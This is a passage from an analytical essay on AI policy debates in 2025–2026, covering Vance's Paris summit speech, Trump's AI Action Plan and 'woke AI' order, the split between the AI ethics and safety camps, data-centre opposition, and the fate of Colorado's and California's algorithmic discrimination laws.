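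Vance also used suspicion of big companies to argue against safety rules. When a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, he said, politicians should ask whether the public or the incumbent will benefit. Goldman had found the same worry about regulatory capture behind the argument over SB 1047. It is a fair question, but it fits that episode badly, since Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed the bill. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, agreed in *reflections on VP Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit* that people should be wary of capture. But he added that big companies were not the only ones predicting serious danger, and that their leaders were still raising the alarm even though they had little incentive to do so under this administration.

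Vance's passages on workers and bias used words that the ethics camp also uses. He said that AI would "never replace human beings", and that workers could expect higher wages and would have a seat at the table for all major policy decisions. This set him apart from technology executives who expect mass unemployment. Brundage, who had helped build a team that worked on AI and jobs, wrote that there was no plan to bring about what Vance described. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI made a similar complaint in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. They thought a worker-centred policy would need strong unions, limits on corporate power and public incentives for AI that helps people do their jobs, and they considered the promise hollow without such commitments.

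Vance meant something quite different by "bias" than ethics researchers do. They use the word for systems that treat some groups of people worse than others, like the health care program that discriminated against Black patients. Vance's example was an image generator that had depicted George Washington as Black. He objected to what he called "ahistorical social agendas", so an attempt to make a system's output more diverse could itself count as bias. Developers trying to reduce bias can therefore end up making opposite changes to the same product, depending on which meaning they use.

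Vance ended by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. Such weapons, he said, are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones. According to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), a tidied-up version of the speech, he then conceded that not all safety concerns disappear, but insisted that the focus now had to be on opportunity. Brundage took the concession seriously. He admitted he was reading between the lines, but thought Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks. He also noticed Vance's promise to protect AI and chips from theft, and suggested that security was becoming "the new safety", a cause that both American parties could support. His guess seemed more plausible in July than it had in February.

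### A declaration about people and the planet

The summit's declaration had little to do with the dangers that worried the delegates at Bletchley. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the text, which was signed by 58 countries, including China, and by the European Union and the African Union Commission. They agreed to reduce the digital divide between rich and poor countries, avoid concentration in the AI market, improve the future of work, and make AI "sustainable for people and the planet". They wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also welcomed an observatory to track AI's energy use and planned a network of others to study its effect on jobs.

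In one short paragraph, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety. They then promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", such as disinformation. They do not mention AI-designed weapons, loss of human control or extinction.

These priorities are much closer to the ethics camp's than to the safety camp's. Mittelstadt and Wachter, for example, had already written about the resources that data centres consume. Tasioulas and colleagues called the declaration a "welcome shift" away from safety rhetoric focused on existential threats. In Paris the safety camp lost the agenda both to these Oxford scholars, who wanted human rights, inclusion and better work, and to Ng, who had also wanted less of that rhetoric but wanted acceleration in its place.

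The text that the United States refused to sign was mostly about inequality, work and the environment, though someone who had heard only Vance's speech might think it was a programme for preventing catastrophe. One explanation is that Trump's allies often used "safety" for the concerns of both camps. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused a non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship around race and gender.

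The US government gave no official reasons for refusing, but a White House official told NPR, the American public radio network, that it would be "inappropriate" to sign before Trump's action plan was ready. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the Americans had questioned the words "sustainable and inclusive AI". Such an objection would fit the administration's views on climate and diversity policy.

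Britain, which had started the series of summits, also refused to sign. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The minister Baroness Twycross gave the same reasons in a letter to a fellow peer that July (Twycross, 2025). A reporter at the Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had declined "apparently for contrary reasons", since the British found the text too weak. Downing Street denied following Trump's lead.

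Not everyone believed Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found it hard to say what the government disagreed with in the text. Tasioulas and colleagues thought Britain was partly aligning itself with the United States. The stated reason is at least plausible, because a government worried about AI and national security would find almost nothing on the subject in the declaration. But signing a weak text commits a government to little, and Britain did sign the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

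### How reporters divided the world

Reporters had covered SB 1047 as a dispute involving California's legislature and technology industry, but in Paris they covered a dispute among governments. The Associated Press (AP) report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), described a "widening three-way rift". The United States wanted a hands-off approach to encourage innovation, Europe wanted strict rules for safety and accountability, and China was expanding AI through state-backed companies.

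The article also included facts that complicate this picture. China had signed the declaration alongside Europe. Macron presented Europe as a "third way" between America and China, and announced, "We're in the race." Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape and said an AI investment programme had reached €200 billion. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Macron also favoured less red tape, but defended regulation as necessary for trustworthy AI. Vance did not hear this because he had left after his own speech. Europe had largely accepted that it was competing, and disagreed with the United States about how much regulation was compatible with that.

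NPR presenter Leila Fadel introduced Deepa Shivaram's *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* by recalling that the summits began as a way to get world leaders talking about AI safety. She remarked that the series was becoming "less and less about safety". Shivaram concluded that, for the Trump administration, less focus on safety and regulation was the way to keep an edge. This combines the safety-versus-innovation frame with the competition frame, since the reason for focusing less on safety is now national advantage. A second AP report, *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025), similarly linked Vance's deregulation to "maintaining U.S. dominance".

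Hardly anyone from the safety camp appears in this coverage. In the longer AP report, the warning about losing control of AI comes from a French admiral at NATO. NPR interviewed a law professor and an analyst at a foreign-policy think tank. The BBC quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a fact-checking charity and a trade body for AI companies. It also reported that Vance wanted pro-growth policies prioritised over safety, but left out the concession at the end of his speech. These are only a few reports, but the pattern follows from the event, because the public disagreement at a meeting of governments is between presidents and ministers, and campaigners only comment on it.

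Advocates of light regulation were delighted. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European caution. The institute, a free-market think tank that had organised a letter against SB 1047, blamed "anti-innovation interest groups" for trying to slow or pause AI at earlier summits. It also described Biden's policy as fear-based and quoted his "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a document about unsafe, ineffective and biased algorithms. Like Andreessen in his manifesto, R Street saw people who feared catastrophe and people who feared discrimination as one opposing side.

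At the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) applauded Vance for moving "beyond safety debates" and then applied the speech to domestic politics, where legislators in Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering what Richards called EU-style rules. He warned that the United States might fall behind its competitors if states kept regulating separately, and he wanted Congress to set a single national strategy. His warning added international competition to OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

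Other governments also stopped talking about risk. Kraus found that the word "safety" did not appear in the statement on AI that the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued at their 2025 summit in Canada. Two years earlier, the same group had written a code of conduct for developers that covered biological threats and self-replicating models. Kraus considered Trump's influence the main cause of the change, but also pointed to rivalry with China, industry lobbying, and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable.

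### The plan to win the race

On 23 July, Trump launched his advisers' AI plan, six months to the day after the order that had called for it. The full title is "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", and in the foreword Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction describes a race that America and its allies must win "just like we won the space race" (White House, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

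The first of the plan's three parts is about innovation. The White House asked businesses and the public which federal regulations were holding AI back, so that agencies could change them. Agencies that fund AI were to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where a state's rules might make the funding less effective. The government would buy language models only from developers who kept them free from "top-down ideological bias". Trump reinforced this demand the same day with an order against "woke AI". The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to managing AI risk.

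The White House strongly encouraged open models, which opponents of SB 1047 had said the bill would endanger. It gave some of the same reasons as those opponents, such as the needs of start-ups and researchers, but added that open models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value". Ion Stoica had made a similar point when he argued against SB 1047.

The second part covers data centres, chip factories and the electricity to run them, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" The third covers relations with other countries. The government would help companies export complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and would oppose Chinese influence in the international bodies that set technical standards. It would also tighten export controls on chips, perhaps by using features that reveal a chip's location.

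After Vance's speech, few people expected the rest of the plan. Analysts at Just Security, a website on national security law, noticed that it "shies away from the word 'safety'" but contains many safety measures. Officials would work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Institutions that receive federal money for scientific research would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers, because AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The government would also prepare to respond when AI systems fail.

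In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, the White House admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It therefore proposes research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. Brauner and Chan had cited the same lack of understanding in 2023, but they feared a loss of control, while the White House worried that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The safety camp thus got some of the research it wanted, but for reasons of national competition.

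Safety groups were pleasantly surprised by Trump's AI Action Plan. In *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, from the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute thought parts of it were a step in the right direction, but regretted that it did not discuss loss of control. The article also pointed out that the government wanted better tests for dangerous abilities, yet companies still had no obligation to test anything. SB 1047 would have required testing. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Action Plan* called the measures "much better than might have been expected".

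Civil-rights and consumer groups were much more critical of the plan. Iyer (2025), in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, collected statements from more than a dozen organisations and politicians. Portia Allen-Kyle of Color of Change, a racial-justice group, said the plan would accelerate "every harm we've been fighting", and cited wrongful arrests after facial recognition and loan denials to qualified Black applicants. In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of ignoring well-documented harms to people and the environment. The Center for Democracy and Technology liked the sections on security and testing but called the plan as a whole a missed opportunity.

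The administration had mocked worries about safety in February, but in July it gave the safety camp several things it wanted and the ethics camp very little. Dangers such as biological weapons fit easily into a story about national security, unlike discrimination in lending, and the administration regarded much of the work against such discrimination as ideological. Both camps objected to the pressure on states. Carson called it a cause for concern, and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that it would stifle local efforts to protect people from biased systems.

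### Would caution hand the lead to China?

The White House expected whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. People who make the competition argument add that China is close enough to overtake the United States, as DeepSeek seemed to show. They argue that regulation slows the companies that have to obey it, and American law does not bind developers in Beijing. They conclude that a strict American law would make it more likely that an authoritarian government builds powerful AI first, and would not prevent it from being built.

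R Street also argued that if regulation ruins Western technology companies, autocratic governments will fill the void, and free speech, privacy and civil rights will suffer around the world. This argument gives people in the ethics camp a reason to want less regulation, since anyone who objects to AI surveillance should not want China to be its leading exporter. The White House made a similar argument that might appeal to the safety camp. It said that because American models are the most advanced, the risks they present are a preview of what adversaries will soon have, so the leading country can study those risks first.

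These are serious arguments, and R Street's concern about authoritarian technology does not depend on exaggerating what AI can do. The weakest claim is probably that regulation would make America lose its lead. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, argued in Iyer's collection that the real constraints on American AI were training data, computing power and research talent. Carson thought safeguards would help, because a country cannot lead in a technology that its people do not trust. The plan partly supports him, since it attributes slow AI adoption in fields such as health care to distrust and to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", as well as to complex regulation.

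Some critics accepted that the United States was in a race with China but disagreed about how to win it. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, attacked the Trump administration for letting Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. In a passage quoted by Transformer, he said the sales threatened "American dominance in AI" for the sake of one chipmaker's short-term profits. Export controls are a burdensome regulation of an American industry, yet people who want to beat China often want more of them. The competition argument therefore supports any rules that hurt the rival more than they hurt the United States, rather than deregulation in general.

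Gregory Allen, the think-tank analyst NPR interviewed, agreed that overregulation was a risk but warned that abandoning safety altogether would give China an opportunity to lead on it. China had already shown interest in that role in Paris, where its vice-premier said Beijing wanted to help set global rules and his government signed the declaration that the Americans refused to sign.

Kraus worried about dangers that do not depend on who is ahead. Terrorists could use AI to create a pathogen, or people could lose control of autonomous machines, and the consequences would cross borders whichever country had built the model. Governments that wait for a crisis will have to respond without the institutions or the trust they need. He noted that Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Someone who believes in the race can reply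 that America will negotiate better from a position of strength, but that is still an argument for negotiating at some point. They can also reply that China will break its promises, though that objection applies to all arms control.

The comparison with the space race also raises a problem. The space race had a clear goal, which was to put a man on the Moon. The White House wants to "achieve and maintain" dominance in AI, which has no end point, so if rules are postponed until the race is over, they may never be adopted.

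The strength of the argument depends on how long a rule would delay American companies and how far ahead they are, and neither side estimated either one in these exchanges. A two-week test hardly matters to a country with a one-year lead, but it might matter to one with a one-month lead. The argument is much stronger against the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 than against a duty to publish a safety plan.

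### From an industry's interest to a nation's

In 2024 a supporter of SB 1047 could answer arguments about innovation by pointing out who was making them, as Lovely did in The Nation. This is harder when the arguments come from a government, which claims to speak for the whole country, than when they come from investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. People who disagree with a government plan called "Winning the Race" can also look as if they want their country to lose.

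Companies were still involved in the dispute, but some now described their position in terms of national competition. TechNet, a trade association that had opposed SB 1047, thanked the administration for working with industry and looked forward to "ensuring America's global AI dominance". Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) called the plan "the tech and AI industry's dream". According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, Trump launched it at an event hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum and the All-In podcast. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts that podcast, had signed the plan as Trump's special adviser for AI. Reporters who wrote that the government opposed regulation to beat China accurately described its stated reason, but the policy also suited investors who had opposed regulation for other reasons.

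Safety advocates also adjusted their language. Dan Hendrycks had already defended SB 1047 as a national security measure. When criticising the pressure on states, Carson defended safeguards as necessary "for America to lead on AI". Advocates who argue this way may persuade officials concerned about China, but they also concede that leading is the goal.

Trump kept using the word "dominance". In December 2025 he signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order aimed at state AI laws. It opens by promising American "dominance across many domains" and says that he revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

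## What happened to the ethics camp?

*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that the Colorado AI Act was the only law Donald Trump criticised by name in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. Colorado had passed the act to stop automated systems from discriminating against people seeking jobs, loans or homes. Trump evidently thought the ethics camp was still active. But the camp had played only a small part in the coverage of SB 1047 and the Paris summit, perhaps because it had lost its influence over governments or because the word "safety" had come to cover its concerns as well. It may also have moved on to corporate power and data centres, or merged into a general left-wing opposition to AI. These explanations are compatible, and there is some evidence for each.

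### Trump's order against "woke AI"

The ethics camp had some influence in Washington under Joe Biden. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, a talk for new AI journalists, Justen says the camp's research inspired the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" that Biden's White House released in 2022. In a speech on the sidelines of the Bletchley summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris said that harms AI was already causing "also feel existential" to many people. Biden also set rules for the AI that federal agencies bought and used. The AI Now Institute, one of the camp's main research organisations, considered these rules a bright spot in a mostly poor record.

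Trump used the government's buying power for a different purpose. On 23 July 2025, the day he launched his action plan, he signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that allows agencies to buy a large language model only if the developer follows two principles. The model must be "truth-seeking", meaning it answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can easily see them. A company can show what judgments a model contains by disclosing its standing instructions. If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke these terms, the company must pay for the model's removal.

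The order does not apply to models sold to private customers, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate those. Ethics researchers probably had more reason to worry about the order's definition of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). It includes discrimination by race or sex, which they oppose, but also concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which many of them use to explain discrimination. Trump called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", applying the safety camp's adjective to a different concern, as Harris had done less than two years earlier.

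Reports of the signing focused on the culture war. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) and Michigan Public (2025) both quoted Trump's remark that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A Brookings analysis examined what a ban on "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice, and assumed that it could not require algorithms to favour discrimination.

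The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had already changed its instructions to outside scientists who worked with the institute. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) discusses the change, which Wired uncovered. NIST told the scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", and removed "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, so the change affected the safety camp as well as the ethics camp. The government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

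Britain distinguished more clearly between the two camps. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would set up a new team on criminal misuse of AI but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would go on assessing serious risks from frontier models, so much of what the safety camp wanted from it survived.

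Kyle told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff had always had, and that their work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent, in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the government had previously committed to tackling a whole range of social harms through the institute. They may both have been right, in which case the ethics camp lost a government commitment but little actual work.

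The Independent reported the renaming as a story about bias. Fortune (2025) grouped it with threatened cuts at the American institute as part of an "innovation-first trend". eWeek's headline, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, framed it as safety versus innovation. That headline is hard to reconcile with the article, because an institute that is adding a team on crime has not obviously lost interest in safety.

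The ethics camp clearly lost influence over the US government, but this does not fully explain why it appeared less in the news. Justen points out that nobody from the safety camp held power in Trump's White House either, and that the administration often attacked both camps.

### The stretching of "safety"

In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase everyone supports but people define differently. About a decade earlier, researchers had used "AI safety" to refer to the danger that an advanced AI would develop its own goals and destroy civilisation. Ethics researchers then drew attention to biased software in policing, lending and hiring, and ChatGPT raised further worries about misinformation and hate speech. Axios treated all of these concerns as kinds of AI safety. Elon Musk was promoting another meaning, in which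 making AI safe included removing guardrails that he believed teach it to lie for political correctness.

The wider meaning of "safety" may partly explain why the ethics camp became harder to see. If a reporter calls everyone who wants regulation a safety advocate, a civil-rights lawyer and a person worried about extinction get the same label. It also made it easier for opponents to attack both camps together, as Ted Cruz did when he complained about "so-called 'safety' standards" on race and gender.

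Justen writes that as the safety camp grew after 2023, its members also began to worry about job losses, children's safety and the concentration of power in a few companies. A reporter writing about AI taking jobs might have called the ethics camp in 2023, but by 2025 could also have quoted the safety camp.

Some people in or near the ethics camp claimed the word "safety". The AI Now Institute lists "Safety & Security" among its research areas and says its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, published a report in April 2025 on how weakened safety frameworks endanger national security. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) described going to a conference on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He compared it to "attending a church service for someone else's faith", but still thought the debate needed skeptics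 like him.

The ethics and safety camps still disagreed, even though both now used the word "safety". In November 2026 Khlaaf contributed to an article headlined "The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot". She distinguished real safety concerns from what the AI Now Institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and recommended established risk assessment methods. Two months earlier, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball had dismissed fears of an AI apocalypse as a distraction, as bluntly as anyone did in 2023. He also thought that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

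The broad meaning of "safety" was also easy to undo. Eight months after Axios described that meaning, the British government replaced the word with "security" and left bias out.

### The argument of *Artificial Power*

In June 2025 the AI Now Institute published *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a long report on the politics of the AI industry. It warned people already fighting "corporate consolidation, economic injustice, tech oligarchy, and rising authoritarianism" that they would lose unless they also took on the AI industry.

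The AI Now Institute argues that people cannot hold the AI industry accountable to the public, even as it reshapes markets and institutions, unless they confront the power of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. By that reasoning, fixing one biased hiring program does little good if the same few companies still decide what AI is built for and who has to live with it.

The report also explains why these companies are so hard to oppose. Their supporters present AI as inevitable and essential to American prosperity and dominance, and regulation as needless bureaucracy. Governments then turn to industrial policy, helping a national industry with money and favourable rules. The AI Now Institute blames Biden for some of this. His officials first presented a public computing programme for researchers as a counterweight to the big companies, but in 2024 they recast it as a way to compete with China.

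The report argues that the safety camp helped industry, mostly without meaning to. It says talk of existential risk often "eclipsed" the harm companies were already doing, and drew attention away from passing new laws and enforcing old ones. This charge of distraction dates from 2023, but the report adds a more specific complaint, that most work on safety was voluntary and led by industry. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with the data company Scale AI. The report concludes that interest in catastrophe brought governments closer to the companies they should have been supervising.

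The added complaint is stronger than the original charge because it does not depend on how much attention the public can give. But the institutes had little choice, because without a law requiring developers to cooperate, they could test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. SB 1047, the most prominent attempt to make testing compulsory, had failed.

The authors sympathize with SB 1047, which they describe as a set of basic documentation and review requirements for a very narrow class of models, and they harshly criticize the companies that fought it. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months OpenAI was lobbying against the bill. They write that the fight "opened the floodgates for pitting regulation against innovation". Afterwards, Republicans targeted groups that supported similar laws. A new California bill, SB 813,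 gained support even though, the authors say, it would let companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defence in court.

"Opened the floodgates" is probably too strong if it means the argument began with SB 1047. France, Germany and Italy had already opposed strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations about Colorado's discrimination law when he signed it in May 2024, months before Newsom's veto. But the bill's defeat showed that warnings about innovation could help stop a popular bill, so it makes sense that others then tried the same argument.

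### Data centres

The ethics camp was already writing about corporate power and data centres in 2023, so it is misleading to say that it abandoned its old subjects for corporate power. AI Now's report for that year was titled "Confronting Tech Power", and Mittelstadt and Wachter were writing about the water that data centres use. Many other people later came to care about these things too. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) counts 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, that were blocked or stalled in 2025 with the help of local opposition. Residents often objected to pollution and public subsidies.

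Environmental groups also began using arguments that had been common in the ethics camp. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) is mainly about energy and water, but it also warns of lost jobs and corporate consolidation. The Climate and Community Institute proposes a "race" towards a liveable world in place of the one with China.

Ethics organisations helped with these campaigns. In April 2026 the AI Now Institute published a toolkit of state and local policies to stop "rampant" data-centre expansion. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of Data & Society, a New York research institute, covers its work on data centres in Virginia, Pennsylvania and California.

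A week after the November 2026 midterm elections, the AI Now Institute attacked a bill before Congress. *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry that would speed up data centre construction in exchange for token protection from higher electricity costs. It also objects to *preemption*, federal action that blocks or overrides state laws, because the bill would take away some of the few powers that state, local and tribal authorities have over big technology companies. AI Now said that voters had just rejected the AI build-out and elected candidates who wanted to halt new data centres. The statement's summary of the case against the bill does not mention discrimination.

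Data centres can also divide the ethics camp from parts of the safety camp, because people who mainly fear losing control of a frontier model may not object to new power lines. *Artificial Power* criticises a coalition of fossil-fuel companies and technology lobbyists for supporting a 2024 bill to speed up permits for energy projects. In a footnote, the AI Now Institute attributes the coalition's letter to Americans for Responsible Innovation (Brad Carson's group) and others.

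### "Bluesky AI"

Justen gives a simpler account, in which the "Ethics & Bias" camp gradually merged into a broader left-leaning coalition that is largely opposed to AI, "at least in its current form". He calls the coalition "Bluesky AI", after the social network. Its members still care about bias and badly paid data workers, but they also object to AI's use of energy and water, its effect on critical thinking and its use of copyrighted work. Justen remarks that a typical safety advocate "loves a good Waymo ride", and he thinks the coalition's members tend to despise AI products more than people who expect AI to end the world do.

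Some of the evidence supports him. *Artificial Power* is written for people who are fighting oligarchy and authoritarianism, and few conservatives would describe themselves that way. In November 2026 a fellow at the AI Now Institute appeared on a podcast about "Progressive Priorities for the New Democratic Congress". In *The Data Center Storm*, Finn (2026) presented AI Now's ideas at a workshop for Red Wine & Blue, a political network of suburban women. One slide defined AI as "hyper consolidation of Big Tech power", which suggests an aim beyond improving the technology.

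But Finn told the same audience that AI Now is a fully independent research organisation that takes no money from corporate donors and works with a broad coalition of allies. This is compatible with Justen's description, because an independent organisation can belong to a left-leaning coalition. The word "merged" is doubtful, though, since AI Now still has its own staff, research and priorities.

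The cause is also less left-wing than the organisations. Juan González, a presenter of Democracy Now!, observed in May 2026 that the movement against data centres cuts across all political views. A Republican farmer does not become part of "Bluesky AI" by opposing a data centre next door. Justen himself writes that the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren all opposed a ban on state AI laws in 2025.

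The name can also lead readers to judge a field of research by posts on social media, where the angriest people are often the most visible. Most of the ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied were presumably not written to express hatred of chatbots. Justen's employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, gets money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of the safety camp. He disclosed this at the start and recommended *Artificial Power* to readers who wanted the other side's view. But his audience was about to report on AI, and the name "Bluesky AI" would make a civil-rights group's complaint about tenant screening easier to dismiss.

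### California's discrimination bill

Meanwhile, the ethics camp and its allies were trying to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination. In 2024 California's legislature considered AB 2930 at the same time as SB 1047. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the Assembly, wanted to ban discriminatory AI in areas such as housing, finance, insurance and health care, with a fine of $25,000 per violation. Developers would have had to assess their systems' effects and send the results to the state's Civil Rights Department.

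The bill never reached the governor. KQED reported that a Senate committee narrowed it to employment, where two state agencies were already drafting rules, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it. She said that California already had strong protections against discrimination, but that "under these systems we need more information".

The story seems to support AI Now's claim that existential risk eclipsed material harm. Alex Hanna, head of research at Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, told KQED that SB 1047 "got the most noise for God knows what reason". She thought legislators had focused too much on existential risk, and would have preferred them to consider a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations.

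But the list of opponents suggests a different reason for AB 2930's failure. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied on both bills, but AB 2930 also faced nearly 100 companies from many other industries, including the health insurer Blue Shield of California, the drug company Pfizer and the dating app Bumble. SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers, whereas a discrimination law applies to anyone who uses AI to make important decisions about people. Those companies would have had a reason to fight AB 2930 even if nobody had mentioned extinction that year.

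Not everyone who supported AB 2930, the discrimination bill, resented SB 1047. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which lobbied for AB 2930, said its failure left "gaping holes" in California's rules, but she called the passage of SB 1047 important progress.

### The Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado had more success at first. In May 2024 it became the first state with a comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The Colorado AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about things like education, jobs, loans, health care, housing or insurance. It would have required developers and the organisations using their systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The organisations using the systems would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess the systems' impact.

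Polis soon wanted to change the law. CFO Dive reported that state officials were worried about its effect on innovation and competition. Polis also supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, although Colorado's own attorney general opposed it. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their 2025 session and again in a special session that summer. They postponed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

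In his December 2025 executive order, Trump objected that the ban on algorithmic discrimination in Colorado's AI law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently (quoted in Colorado Politics, *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*, 2025).

There is a real problem behind this argument. Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts that people in one racial group are more likely to miss payments, perhaps because they are poorer on average. The model will reject them more often, and the bank might have to ignore accurate information to equalise rejection rates. But a rejection is a decision, not a factual claim, so it is odd to call a different decision false. In other cases, removing a bias makes a system more accurate. For example, a better measure of illness would have made the health care program that discriminated against Black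 patients fairer and more accurate.

In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department supported the suit. xAI argued that the law violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that "algorithmic discrimination" was too vague a term. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the law that summer. On 12 May legislators passed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed two days later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) sets out its terms.

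According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators removed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider. Many industries are exempt, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. However, small businesses that use these systems no longer have a special exemption, according to Alston & Bird, so the law is broader than the old one in that respect.

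If a landlord's software rejected Black applicants twice as often as equally reliable white ones, the original law would have required the landlord to look for this pattern and take reasonable care to prevent it. The ethics camp lost that requirement in the new law. A rejected applicant may still learn that software was involved and correct a mistaken eviction record, but she sees only her own application. If everything in it is accurate, she cannot discover that the system treats people like her worse. Ordinary housing discrimination laws still apply, but she would need evidence to use them.

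The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and both sides were still arguing about the details in late 2026. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least another twelve months before companies had to comply. Weiser's department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC* that California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. The ethics camp will therefore enter 2027 with some new legal protections in two states, but the original Colorado AI Act never applied to anyone.

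### Ethics stories or innovation stories?

Reporters often framed Colorado's law as a story about innovation. In July 2025 the local television station KOAA opened a report on a consumer-protection law by saying that the global AI race was "heating up" (*Colorado could lose federal funding as Trump administration targets AI regulations*). The Denver newspaper Westword described the special session as an attempt to keep the law from hindering technological innovation. Pluribus News, which covers state politics, reported in May 2025 that bills in several states were failing or shrinking because of economic concerns. It linked the change to Trump's policy of "AI dominance" and quoted a Virginia legislator who had sponsored an anti-discrimination bill and saw a coordinated effort to stop such laws.

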